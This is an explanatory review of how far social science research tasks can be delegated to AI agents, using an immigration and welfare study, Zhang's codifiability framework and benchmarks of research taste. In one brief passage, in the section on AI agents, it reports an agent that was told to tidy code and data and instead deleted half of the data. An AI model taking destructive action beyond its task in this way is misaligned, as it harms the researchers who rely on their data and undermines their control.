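# Delegating social science research to AI: which judgements can be handed off and which should stay with the researcher

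## How a social science study is made, and what AI agents can now do in it

Quantitative social science uses numerical records of human life, such as survey answers, election returns and tax files, to answer questions about how societies work. A researcher reads the literature, chooses a question, designs a comparison that could answer it, gathers and cleans data, runs the statistical analysis, interprets the results and writes them up for publication. These steps are called the research pipeline. Every step requires judgements, and until recently people made nearly all of them. AI agents can now make them too. An AI agent is a language model that works through many steps by itself, reading files, running code and searching the web while keeping track of what it has done. Delegating means letting an agent make a decision or produce a result that the researcher then uses, whether or not anyone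 checks it.

### From a question to an estimate

Political economists have long asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Alberto Alesina and Edward Glaeser argued in 2004 that ethnic diversity helps to explain why the United States has a smaller welfare state than Europe, and many scholars inferred that rising immigration would reduce support for the welfare state in Europe. In *Does Immigration Undermine Public Support for Social Policy?* (2014), Brady and Finnigan tested this claim with surveys from 17 affluent democracies. Immigration might weaken a welfare state through budgets, party politics or public opinion, so a researcher must first decide which to study. Brady and Finnigan chose public opinion and asked whether people are less inclined to support social policies where there is more immigration.

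That is a question about cause and effect, and surveys record only associations. An identification strategy is the argument and design that justify reading an association as an effect. The usual obstacle is confounding, in which a third factor influences two things and makes them appear linked even though neither affects the other. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, a guide for the human sciences, gives the example of smoking, which causes both yellow fingers and cancer, so scrubbing smokers' hands would not lower their cancer rate. In the immigration case, a strong job market could draw in migrants and also make citizens less interested in unemployment benefits. Brady and Finnigan's summary for general readers, *Immigration does not undermine public support for social policy* (2014), therefore lists the employment rate among the control variables, which are factors a statistical model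 holds constant.

Brady and Finnigan also had to decide what to compare, and they compared countries both with each other and with themselves at an earlier date. A comparison of Sweden with the United States mixes immigration with everything else that differs between the two countries. Comparing Sweden in 2006 with Sweden in 1996 removes the stable differences but leaves whatever else changed in those ten years.

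The next step is measurement, and immigration can be measured in several ways. The stock of immigration is the share of residents born abroad at one moment, and the flow is the change produced by people arriving and leaving. In 2006 about a fifth of Australia's population was foreign-born, against 10.6% of Spain's, but Spain's share had quadrupled in a decade. A researcher who measures stock will therefore rank Australia well above Spain, while one who measures recent change may well rank Spain higher. Support for social policy can also be measured in several ways. The International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), the long-running cross-national survey that Brady and Finnigan used, includes six relevant questions, one of which is whether government has a responsibility to provide a job for everyone who wants one.

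Execution, which means cleaning data and running code, also involves decisions, many of them so small that nobody writes them down. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, came across one in the 1996 income data, where the value 999,996 stands for "no answer". Leaving it in place gives everyone who skipped the question an income of nearly a million. Brady and Finnigan's archived program shows how they handled this value, but their 2014 article and its supplement don't explain it.

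The analysis yields an estimate, which is the size of effect most compatible with the data if the statistical model's assumptions hold. Suppose a one-point rise in immigration goes with a fall in support of 0.02 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread). To judge whether an estimate that small would turn up even if immigration had no effect, researchers usually use the p-value. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines it as the probability of a test result at least as large as the observed one if every assumption behind the calculation were correct, including the hypothesis under test, which is usually that the effect is zero. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is 0.05 or less.

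A 95% confidence interval is the range of effect sizes that the same kind of test would not reject, meaning those with p-values above 0.05. If the invented estimate had an interval from −0.05 to 0.01, zero would lie inside it, and the p-value for "no effect" would be about 0.19. The 95% means that, over many valid applications of the procedure, 95% of the intervals contain the true value. It is not the probability that this particular interval does. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found persistent misreadings in every group, including researchers and teachers of methodology.

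### From estimates to a conclusion

Each estimate comes from one specification, a complete set of analysis choices covering the outcome, sample, control variables, model and method for computing the standard errors, which express how precise the estimate is. There are always many defensible specifications, and the freedom to choose among them is called researcher degrees of freedom. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, an ethnographic study of researchers at work, traces the term to a 2011 paper by Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn. *Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies* (Wicherts, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2016) lists 34 such freedoms for psychology alone, from the wording of the hypothesis to the final report.

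This freedom does damage when researchers let results guide their choice of analysis. Greenland and colleagues stress that one assumption behind a p-value is that nobody picked the analysis because of its result. If a researcher runs 20 independent tests of an effect that does not exist, the chance that at least one is significant at the 0.05 level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Specifications that share a dataset are not independent, so the real figure is usually lower, but a reader who sees only the one significant result cannot correct for the other 19 tests.

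Brady and Finnigan reported many estimates, and Engzell (2023) plots 174 of them in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*. Most showed no clear effect. A larger foreign-born share went with lower support for guaranteed jobs, while net migration and growth in the foreign-born share went with higher support on the other questions. The next step was the verdict, the conclusion drawn from the estimates. Brady and Finnigan treated the null results as the main pattern and offered tentative explanations for the rest. They suggested that people unsettled by rapid immigration may want more protection from the state, and that people who think the number of jobs is fixed may resent sharing them.

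Their article concludes that the results "mostly fail to support" the hypothesis. In their summary for general readers, they go further and say that immigration does not undermine support. According to Greenland and colleagues, a non-significant result is compatible with many effect sizes, so readers have to check the interval to see whether it includes a harmful effect large enough to matter. The positive estimates are some evidence for the stronger claim, but moving from the first claim to the second was the researchers' own judgement, not an output of their statistical software.

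### Seventy-three teams, one dataset

*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) tested how much such choices matter by giving the immigration question to 161 researchers in 73 teams. This is a many-analyst study, in which independent teams answer the same question with the same data. Of the participants, 83% had taught data analysis, and 70% had published on the topic or on a relevant method. To get to know the data, each team first reproduced Brady and Finnigan's numbers from part of the ISSP. It then designed the test it thought best, with up to five survey waves and 31 countries available, and submitted its plan before running the test. Everyone who finished became a co-author whatever they found, so nobody had a reason to aim for a striking result.

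The teams reached conflicting results. Seventy-one of them produced numerical results, from 1,253 models, no two of which were identical. About a quarter of the estimates were negative and significant, as the hypothesis predicts, and 16.9% were positive and significant. The rest, a little more than half, had confidence intervals that included zero. Breznau and colleagues then coded 107 decisions, from the choice of outcome to the software, and tried to predict the estimates from them, but 95.2% of the variance in the numerical results stayed unexplained. Neither expertise nor prior beliefs about immigration was significantly associated with what a team found.

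The written conclusions varied as well. Some teams judged stock and flow separately, so there were 89 conclusions in all. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23, and judged in 12 that these data could not test it. The share of a team's tests that supported its conclusion explained only about a third of the deviance (a measure of variation for outcomes that fall into categories). The teams had no common rule for what counted as support, so they could reach different conclusions from the same results.

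Engzell thinks the alarm is overdone. The teams used six outcomes, several measures of immigration and different sets of countries and years, so in Engzell's view they were testing several hypotheses, and it would have been remarkable if their results had agreed. Engzell adds that much of the variation is among estimates from the same team, that most estimates are close to zero, and that the study may well count as a successful replication of Brady and Finnigan's null finding. Engzell also argues that observational data can support only limited conclusions about a causal claim. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to watch what researchers do in a common situation, when they are given a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. They were not trying to find the best test or to replicate anything.

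Engzell is persuasive about the estimates. Part of what looked like noise was disagreement about which question to ask, which each team settled without saying so when it picked its variables. It is harder to explain why a team's conclusion was only loosely tied to its own tests, since the team drew that conclusion after making all those choices.

Whether politics influenced them is in dispute. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, studied the same teams and reported that researchers' views on immigration policy were linked to their findings. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the numbers but traced the link to a coding error that effectively dropped 80 data points from four teams. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking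 from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny that there was such an error. Whoever is right about the code, a finding that depends on how four teams are coded is weak support for a general claim about bias.

The immigration question is probably a hard case. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five analysts independently reanalysed one claim from each of 100 published studies. Only 34% of the reanalyses matched the original result within a narrow tolerance (0.05 on a standardised scale of effect size), but 74% reached the original conclusion and 2% found the opposite effect. So analysts' choices often change the estimated effect size but less often reverse the finding, at least where the original claim was fairly specific.

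### From statistical software to AI agents

Machines have been taking over parts of this work for half a century. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (Zhang, 2026) divides the history into four waves. From the 1970s to the 1990s, statistical packages such as SPSS and Stata replaced manual calculation. In the 2000s, web scraping, online surveys and linked administrative records changed how researchers collect data. In the 2010s, machine-learning classifiers and topic models made it possible to analyse text in bulk. Throughout these three waves, people still designed the studies and interpreted the results. Stata fits the regression its user specifies, and the user has to judge whether it is the right one. Software did make some small choices by default, such as dropping every respondent with a missing answer, which users may not notice. In the fourth wave, which Zhang dates from 2024, machines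 also take on some of the reasoning, and language models now propose research designs, causal diagrams and identification strategies.

A chatbot, in Zhang's sense, takes a query and returns a reply. It can suggest a regression, but the researcher has to run it, read the output and ask the next question. An agent can do these steps itself. The language model writes a command, a surrounding program runs it, and the model uses the output to decide on the next command. If a script fails, the agent reads the error message and rewrites the script. It can also save notes and files, and so carry a decision made during the literature review through to the tables and the text. Many products called chatbots can now run code and search too, so the difference is one of degree. For research, the important difference is how many decisions the system makes between one human instruction and the next.

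That number can be large. In Brookings' *The train has left the station*, social scientists describe giving an agent a short file of instructions and receiving, in under an hour, a twenty-page report on how businesses responded to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, with statistical analyses and replication files. Another agent, told to tidy some code and data, deleted half of the data, which its user later recovered. *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) studies the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project, an open platform where agents generate entire research papers. Alizadeh and colleagues gave the immigration question to two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex. Each ran the task twenty times, from research design to written conclusion, with no human intervention and no memory of earlier runs.

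The quality of AI agents' work is no longer easy to dismiss, though Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports that only 20% of surveyed social scientists used such agents regularly early that year. In *AI economic research is getting really good* (Irwin, 2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman, who once chaired the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, judges properly checked AI output to be more reliable on facts than any human. He would now choose AI systems over a staff of twenty economists for most of the council's analysis. He also finds AI less creative than the best people and better at routine analysis than at new ideas, but notes that each new model changes what counts as routine.

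Automating judgement differs from automating arithmetic because judgements often have no single correct answer to check against. A second software package will expose a miscalculated average, but there is no comparable check on the choice between stock and flow, or between "fails to support" and "does not undermine". Seventy-three competent teams made different choices, most of them defensible. An agent can therefore make no errors and still produce a different study from the one the researcher would have produced, and a researcher who reads only the finished manuscript may never learn that there was a choice. Seventy-three teams also bring many habits of analysis to a question, whereas a popular agent may bring its own to thousands of studies. Anthropic raises the possibility that those habits will influence what people collectively believe about their society.

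Zhang would divide the work between researchers and AI agents within every stage of the pipeline, largely according to whether a task can be written down as rules. Other possible tests are how well agents perform the task, whether the researcher can check the result, and whether a person has to answer for the decision. These tests can give different answers about whether to delegate the same judgement.

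## Sorting tasks by whether they can be written as rules

Zhang, a sociologist at Stony Brook University, rates research tasks on two dimensions. The first is codifiability, or how far a task can be broken down into explicit rules. Searching the literature scores high because a researcher can write down which databases to query and which papers to include, while inventing a theory scores low. The second is how much a task depends on tacit knowledge, which competent people use but cannot fully put into words. Zhang's examples of tacit knowledge are mostly social, such as knowing who trusts whom in a field, what an editor likes, and which questions specialists consider settled.

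The idea goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a friend's face in a crowd without being able to explain how. Zhang combines this idea with work in labour economics that treats a job as a bundle of tasks and separates the routine ones from the rest. A conventional program does only what its programmer spelled out, so computers took over payroll long before they could hold a conversation. Polanyi's idea may explain the delay, since programmers can't write down rules that nobody can state. Zhang extends this reasoning to AI agents, which on this view work with explicit knowledge and have no access to tacit knowledge.

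### Four types of task

Zhang sorts research tasks into four types. Execution includes running regressions, drawing charts and scanning data files for sensitive information. It needs little tacit knowledge, and Zhang judges agents very good at it. Communication covers drafting, formatting and replying to reviewers. Zhang calls it a "dangerous middle zone" because a draft can read well and still contain errors that only an expert would notice. For planning, which includes choosing an identification strategy and making ethical judgements, Zhang wants the agent to offer options and the researcher to choose. Formulation means finding a new question or noticing that existing theories no longer fit, and Zhang considers the judgement involved "irreducibly human".

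Zhang also rates seven particular tasks:

| Task | Codifiability | Tacit knowledge | Delegate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesising the literature | High | Low | Yes |
| Selecting a method and writing the code | High | Medium | Yes, with oversight |
| Running the analysis | High | Low | Yes |
| Drafting prose | Medium | Medium | Partially |
| Formulating the research question | Low | High | AI assists only |
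| Generating theory | Low | Very high | No |
| Field judgement | None | Extreme | Never |

Field judgement means knowing, for example, whether the leading scholars of residential segregation would find a new angle interesting or tired.

These ratings draw on scholar-skill, a plugin that Zhang developed for Claude Code. It contains 26 skills, each a set of instructions with its own reference documents, code templates and checklists. A coordinating skill takes a project through 18 phases, from a safety check on the data to resubmission after a rejection, with 53 quality checks. The project cannot continue past five hard stops unless it meets minimum standards for data safety, the literature and theory, readiness to draft, citations, and ethics. When scholar-skill has the data, it runs every analysis itself, including extra tests that its simulated reviewers request, and leaves the author only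 jobs such as collecting new data or asking an ethics board to amend its approval. Zhang nevertheless describes it as an assistant that produces options, and intends researchers to weigh, for example, five candidate questions and pick the best rather than accept the first suggestion.

### Ten tasks from the immigration study

Zhang argues that every stage of a study includes some tasks that can be delegated to agents and some that should stay with the researcher. Many people would instead divide the work by stage, with researchers designing the study and agents analysing the data. The table below applies Zhang's definitions to ten tasks from the immigration study, and the results support Zhang's argument. The ratings are illustrative, since Zhang does not discuss that study.

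| Stage | Task | Codifiability | Tacit knowledge | Delegate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | List the control variables that earlier studies used | High | Low | Yes |
| Design | Write code that compares each country with itself at an earlier date | High | Medium | Yes, with oversight |
| Design | Decide whether to hold the employment rate constant | Medium | High | AI offers options |
| Measurement | Turn the income code 999,996 into a missing value | High | Low | Yes |
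| Measurement | Attach each country's foreign-born share to its respondents | High | Low | Yes |
| Measurement | Choose between stock and flow | Medium | High | AI offers options |
| Interpretation | Count the estimates whose confidence intervals include zero | High | Low | Yes |
| Interpretation | Draft the description of the results | Medium | Medium | Partially |
| Interpretation | Choose between "mostly fail to support" and "does not undermine" | Low | High | AI assists only |
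| Interpretation | Judge whether specialists will care about the result | None | Extreme | Never |

Some of these placements are easy to dispute. Whether to control for the employment rate depends on whether employment affects immigration or immigration affects employment, and judging that takes knowledge of particular labour markets. A rule such as "hold constant anything that affects both immigration and support for social policy" is not enough, because immigration may itself change employment, and holding employment constant would then remove part of the effect under study. Much of the knowledge needed is in print, though, so another rater could reasonably lower the tacit score and let an agent decide under supervision.

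The tasks are also harder to separate in practice than in a table. An agent told to attach the immigration figures to the survey has to pick a column, and that determines whether the data measure the stock of immigrants or the flow. A researcher who wants to keep that choice has to recognise that it is part of the routine job and make it before the agent starts.

### Weak points in the framework

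Zhang's paper is conceptual and is based on one system, which Zhang built. Zhang acknowledges that no user study or controlled experiment has validated the framework. It is unknown whether a second sociologist would give the same ratings.

The two dimensions are also less independent than they seem. Across Zhang's seven tasks, tacit knowledge rises almost in step as codifiability falls, and no task scores high on both or low on both. The definitions make this likely, since knowledge that can't be put into words can't be written as rules. Tacit knowledge changes the answer by itself in only two cases. It adds oversight to method selection, and it changes "AI assists only" to "no" for theory. Labelling survey comments with a written codebook has no obvious place in the scheme, because the rules exist but recognising sarcasm still takes a feel for the language. Zhang's diagram of the four types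 is also flawed, because instead of codifiability it plots tacit knowledge against "automation potential", which the framework ought to predict.

Zhang is also inconsistent about who chooses the method. In the table of seven tasks, Zhang rates method selection as highly codifiable and says an agent may do it with oversight. But among the four types, Zhang puts selecting an identification strategy under planning, where the researcher "must own the choices". Scholar-skill nonetheless has a component that selects one of thirteen strategies and writes the argument for it. The conflict is smaller if "method" in the table means the statistical model. Scholar-skill matches models to types of outcome, using one procedure for yes-or-no answers and another for counts, and a textbook could state that rule. Choosing an identification strategy raises questions that no such rule can settle, such as whether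 Sweden in 1996 is a fair comparison for Sweden in 2006. But the table has one entry for both decisions, so someone who used it as a guide might well hand over both.

The premise that AI has no access to tacit knowledge is the most doubtful part, because it fits conventional software much better than language models. Nobody wrote adequate rules for recognising a face, and computers now do it well because they learned from labelled photographs. A language model can likewise learn from examples how a sociology abstract should sound, which few sociologists could explain. Scholar-skill depends on this sort of learning. Its writing component imitates the structure of 127 published papers, with notes on how each one opens and states its contribution. Its simulated reviewers use a table of what each of 22 journals emphasises, although Zhang lists editorial culture among the things an AI cannot know.

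*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) cites an attempt to teach models "scientific taste", meaning a sense of which work matters, from signals such as citations. It also cites a study in which AI agreed with experts more closely about established breakthroughs than about which open questions deserve pursuit, so the learning is partial. A model cannot learn what nobody recorded, such as a remark an editor made over dinner, unless a researcher who heard it tells the model.

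### Checking, cost and roles

Zhang says agents are good at execution tasks because the tasks are codifiable and the outputs are verifiable. Verifiability is a separate criterion, since tasks often have one property without the other. For example, nobody can write rules for discovering a mathematical proof, but software can check a suitably written one line by line.

Models are still weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. This is partly because developers train models by rewarding successful answers (reinforcement learning), which is easiest where software can mark the answers automatically, as in coding and mathematics. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, tried models on tasks that software can't mark this way. When it asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its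 researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks with easily checked answers therefore have two advantages, since developers can train models on them and researchers can catch the models' mistakes.

However, the check has to test the right thing. If an agent leaves 999,996 in the income data, the code runs without an error. A researcher would have to look at the highest incomes to notice, which takes time however capable the model is. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a similar limit on a larger scale in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect the pace of AI's effects on society to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities.

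Another approach considers the consequences of a mistake. The "9A framework" of Zheng and colleagues organises joint human and AI research under nine terms that begin with A. Activity, actor and authority cover what work a project needs, who does it and who may turn a proposal into a decision. Awareness, accountability and adaptability cover how participants share information, deal with objections and revise the arrangement. Achievement, attribution and assurance cover how well the arrangement performs, what caused the performance and how good the evidence is. Zheng and colleagues suggest delegating routine, reversible actions broadly and requiring stronger authorisation for those that are costly, risky or hard to reverse. Rerunning a regression, which takes minutes, and uploading confidential interviews to an outside company are equally easy to write as rules, but the upload cannot be undone.

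Separating who acts from who has authority also reveals a problem with Zhang's advice on planning. In Co-Scientist, a system that Zheng and colleagues describe, AI agents generate and rank hypotheses, and a human scientist selects which ones to test in the laboratory. The scientist has the final say, but whoever controls the list of options can shape a decision without having the power to approve it. If an agent offers three research designs and leaves out a fourth, the researcher who picks among the three has only partly made the choice. Like Zhang's scheme, the 9A framework is conceptual, and nobody has yet tested its proposed relationships in real research.

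The discussion so far leaves out the other people on a project. Davidson's *A relational approach to agentic AI in social science research* describes research as a set of people in roles, each with tasks, and compares four arrangements. In a traditional team, a professor might work with a graduate student and two undergraduate assistants. In augmented research, the professor works alone and uses AI for many tasks while staying involved in each. In automated research, the professor instructs one agent, which passes the coding, drafting and reviewing to other agents. A hybrid team keeps the students and adds agents.

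Davidson prefers the hybrid, partly because students need to do some tasks themselves to learn, even when an agent could do them. On this view, whether to delegate the labelling of a thousand survey comments depends on who would otherwise label them and what that person would learn. Davidson gives no data to support this argument. Davidson also claims that social scientists have a taste no machine can replicate, which is open to the same objection as Zhang's premise. But the argument for letting students practise holds even if machines acquire taste.

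Researchers also need to tell readers what they delegated, and the Generative AI Delegation Taxonomy (GAIDeT) is a checklist for doing so. *GAIDeT*, a blog post by its creators on Leiden Madtrics, explains that researchers name the stage of research, the AI's role in it, the version they used and what they did with the output. Responsibility always stays with the researcher. According to BSPU, the Ukrainian university where two of the creators work, the taxonomy also specifies for each task whether AI can do part of it and how much human oversight it requires.

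*SMARTHEP* (2026), an article about a training network for physics doctoral students, includes such a declaration. It lists proofreading and editing, summarising, and adjusting tone as tasks delegated to Gemini 3 Pro under full human supervision. This is informative for writing tasks, but an entry under "data analysis" would not by itself reveal that an agent had chosen flow over stock. GAIDeT's creators present it as a tool for openness, not enforcement, and concede that it cannot guarantee verification.

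### One task on which the criteria conflict

Suppose a researcher wants to find every earlier study of immigration and support for social policy. An agent should do the search, according to Zhang's ratings, because the rules are explicit and the task needs little tacit knowledge.

A researcher can check the result for invented papers more easily than for missing ones. Scholar-skill looks for each reference in the user's own library and then, if necessary, in outside databases and on the web, which should catch most invented papers. Nothing in the result shows that a paper is missing, so finding it may mean doing the search again.

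The harm a mistake does depends on when someone notices it. Adding an overlooked study to a draft is usually quick. But if that study had already answered the question, and nobody noticed until the team had paid for a new survey, much of the money would be wasted. Davidson's approach also takes into account the graduate student who might have learned the field by doing the search. Davidson would still let an agent do part of the review if that gave assistants more time to label and validate data.

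When the criteria conflict like this, how easily the output can be checked and how much harm a mistake would do should matter more than whether the task can be written as rules. That last criterion was useful for predicting what a machine could do, which researchers can now often find out by trying. A more capable model will make fewer mistakes, but its user still has to consider whether anyone would notice the remaining ones and how much harm they would do. For the literature search, a sensible compromise is to have the agent search first and then have someone who knows the field look for missing papers.

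### How long the ratings last

Zhang's paper dates from March 2026, and claims about what models cannot do go out of date quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained by the end of September 2026. They found that 44% of the findings had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted and 6% had grown stronger. In 2023, for instance, 55% of the works that ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews were fake. Recent models rarely invent references, though some still do.

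The expired findings were mostly failures of capability, such as miscounting letters or overlooking facts in the middle of a long document. The findings that lasted mostly concerned preferences and judgement. For example, models that act as judges now favour their own output more strongly than the original study found. This somewhat supports Zhang's ordering, since weaknesses on well-defined tasks seem to disappear first. But the support is indirect, because Queen and Zou tested published findings about models, not a sample of research tasks.

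The literature that could be used to update the table also lags behind current models. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and reports that the models in papers published in 2026 had a median age of 531 days, so a typical paper from that November tested a model released around June 2025. The wording of abstracts can hide the lag. Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, estimates that about half of the abstracts in an audit stated conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. Only 18.4% of the full papers gave the date of the evaluation.

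Results also depend on the software around the model. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 that worked on open research problems for six days. Experts rejected both of its papers. ScientistTwo, a system that uses the same model for its coding and experiments, wrote papers that human reviewers rated on a par with accepted conference papers. A model might therefore be able to do a task marked "no" in a table if it ran in different software.

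Some ratings should last longer than others. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 empirical records, concludes that statements about what a current system can do are likely to date quickly, while findings about people, workflow and institutions may hold for longer. Zhang's table does not separate these two kinds of claim. The rating for research questions, "AI assists only", could mean that current models propose dull ones, in which case someone should test it again with each major release. It could also mean that the question ought to be the researcher's own, as Zhang argues elsewhere in the paper, and a better model would not change that. The rating for field judgement, "Never", makes sense only as a rule about who ought to decide, because no test of today's models could support a forecast about all future ones.

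## Reviewing the literature and choosing the research question

To choose a research question, someone has to find the earlier papers, summarise them, judge which results to believe, notice what remains unanswered, propose some questions and pick one. Building a theory, an explanation of why an effect should occur, is a further task. AI agents now find and summarise papers well. How well they do the other tasks is disputed, partly because people disagree about what makes a question good.

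### Finding papers that exist

A language model writes by repeatedly adding a likely continuation to the text so far. References have a very regular form, so a model working from memory can produce plausible surnames, a suitable year and a title on the right subject for a paper that does not exist.

VerusCite, a company that checks citations, classed six of the 60 references in one preprint as invented. One of the six gave the real number of a report from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Aaron Chatterji and six co-authors. But the reference had a different title, and after Chatterji it listed five researchers who did not write the report. Invented references often mix true details with plausible false ones.

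They are much rarer than in 2023, as Queen and Zou found, and agents that can search have less need to rely on memory.

Zhang's scholar-skill treats the model's memory of references as unreliable. Before drafting, it collects references from the user's library, and the draft may cite only those. Afterwards it checks every citation against this collection and replaces any that isn't in it with a note that a citation is needed. For references from elsewhere, a separate check searches Crossref, which registers permanent identifiers for publications, then Semantic Scholar, which is useful for preprints, and OpenAlex, which covers more than 250 million works.

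Such a check has to compare titles and authors as well as numbers, since the number in VerusCite's example leads to a real report. A perfect match shows only that the paper exists, so someone still has to read it to learn whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

### Knowing which findings to believe

A complete and accurate reading list can still mislead a researcher, because published papers contain mistakes that don't show in their abstracts. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, had a language model rerun the published data and code of 4,452 articles from five economics journals. For 3,460 of them (78%), the model flagged discrepancies in the article or its appendix. Many of these discrepancies may be trivial, so the figure doesn't measure how many articles reached wrong conclusions.

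Serious errors are less common but not rare. In an investigation with The Economist, Refine, a firm that verifies research, used several AI models and a human reviewer to check 100 papers that the top five economics journals had accepted in 2026. One in ten had at least one grave error (quoted in Cowen, 2026, *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*).

An agent that summarises the literature on immigration and social policy may report that some studies find an effect and others don't, as if each deserved equal weight. A specialist might know that one result depends on a single country, or that another team failed to reproduce it. An agent can find some of this in replication studies and published exchanges, such as the one between Engzell and Breznau, but it can't find doubts that people express only in seminars.

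Cowen also quotes The Economist on an experiment in which Alexis Akira Toda of Emory University looked at papers in economic theory. Toda found that AI makes it easier to check a possible flaw but does not yet reliably replace the person who spots where the flaw might be. A researcher can therefore pick the two or three findings on which a new study depends and ask an agent to try to reproduce them.

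### From a gap to a question

Scholar-skill sorts the literature into established, contested and null findings, mechanisms, and methods, then describes the gap in the research and names the closest earlier paper. If the search was thorough, this step is fairly routine. But a gap alone is a poor reason to do a study. There may be no research on whether immigration reduces support for public libraries because nobody has a reason to think it does.

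To propose questions, scholar-skill generates several angles on the researcher's rough idea, checks them against the literature, and rewrites each as a question about a particular population, setting and mechanism. Five agents then criticise the questions, acting as theorist, methodologist, subject expert, journal editor and devil's advocate. They presumably all run on the same model, in which case their agreement is worth less than agreement among five people.

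Other systems produce candidate research questions in bulk. Schwartz and colleagues report that, for each of 923 articles, their workflow developed an extension that was absent from the original and fitted its aims and assumptions. Novy-Marx and Velikov, in *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, began with results. They searched more than 30,000 accounting measures for ones that predict stock returns, kept 95 that passed strict tests, and had language models write hundreds of complete papers about them. The models wrote several papers on each measure, with different theoretical explanations, all after the result was known. A reader who saw only one of these papers could easily mistake its theory for the reason the study was done.

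When candidate questions take almost no effort to produce, selecting among them matters more. *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research* predicts that the main constraint will move from producing research to judging its claims and deciding which deserve attention. In *reflections on vibe researching*, the economist Joshua Gans says that AI sped up the work, but that shutting people out of it, Gans included, led to pushing lower-quality ideas, whose weaknesses journal reviewers then exposed. This is one researcher's experience, but the explanation is plausible. A colleague's lack of interest is an early sign that an idea may be weak, and the prospect of a year's work used to put people off such ideas.

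### Testing models against a leading political scientist

SnyderBench directly tests whether models can choose good questions in social science. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with James Snyder, a prominent scholar of American politics who once advised Hall. They asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose a causal study of American politics with an important question and a credible design. Each model first received summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste. Running each model 15 times yielded over 260 usable proposals.

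Graders then compared pairs of proposals without knowing who had written them. In each pair, a model had written one proposal, and the other was a condensed version of a highly cited Snyder paper. Some graders were language models, and the rest were doctoral candidates in American politics who did not know Snyder's work well. The graders gave two separate verdicts on each pair. For identification, they chose the design that would more convincingly answer its own question. For contribution, they chose the proposal that would teach them more about an important question or mechanism in American politics, assuming nobody yet knew the answers.

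GPT-4 beat Snyder on identification only 9% of the time. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, a design vulnerable to confounding. Almost all the new frontier models from January 2026 onward usually won on identification. They had started to look for natural experiments, in which some rule or accident separates otherwise similar groups. The models mostly lost on contribution, including recent ones that had won on identification.

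However, the human graders did not agree consistently about contribution, which weakens the claim that AI lacks taste. If two graders often pick opposite winners from the same pair, there is no settled ranking to judge a model against, and its score depends on who did the grading. The claim that AI has taste would face the same difficulty, because if next year's models win on contribution, that might be only because they suit a particular set of graders. Hall and Myers also wonder whether people value such questions because a human asked them.

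Despite the disagreement, the graders preferred the models less often than they would have by choosing at random, which would have been about half the time. Something in Snyder's proposals therefore appealed to them on average. It may have been the importance of the questions, or their familiarity, since highly cited papers help shape what doctoral students learn to regard as important.

*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, also uses experts' preferences as its standard, but in another field, AI safety. It measures how well models can tell which proposal in each of 92 pairs experienced researchers prefer, and estimates how accurately experienced researchers can do this themselves. That estimate matters because if experts often disagree, even an ideal model could not match all of their preferences.

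*TastyBench*, an early-stage project, asked models to predict how quickly papers would gather citations instead of using expert opinion. The models did badly, but *TastyBench* suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of taste.

Models do better on "experimental research taste". Hall and Myers cite an October 2026 analysis by P-Zero, which found that models' ability to direct their own work in AI research has been doubling every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds a human expert baseline. Hall and Myers consider AI research much cleaner than the study of politics and wanted to see how such progress would carry over to a messier field.

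SnyderBench's finding about design should also be discounted somewhat. Nobody carried out the models' proposals, so a model could propose an ideal natural experiment even if the necessary records didn't exist, while Snyder's designs had to work with real data. Condensing a paper also removes many of the checks that make a published design convincing. Many of the papers are decades old, and political scientists now expect stronger causal evidence. The test covers one style of quantitative research on American politics, so its results may not hold for ethnography or history.

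### What happens when someone carries out the ideas

A 2024 computer science study gives another reason for caution about untested proposals. Si, Yang and Hashimoto ran the study with more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the field that develops language software. Reviewers judged language models' ideas to be more novel than those of experts but less feasible, as Li (2026) recounts in *The Ideation Bottleneck*.

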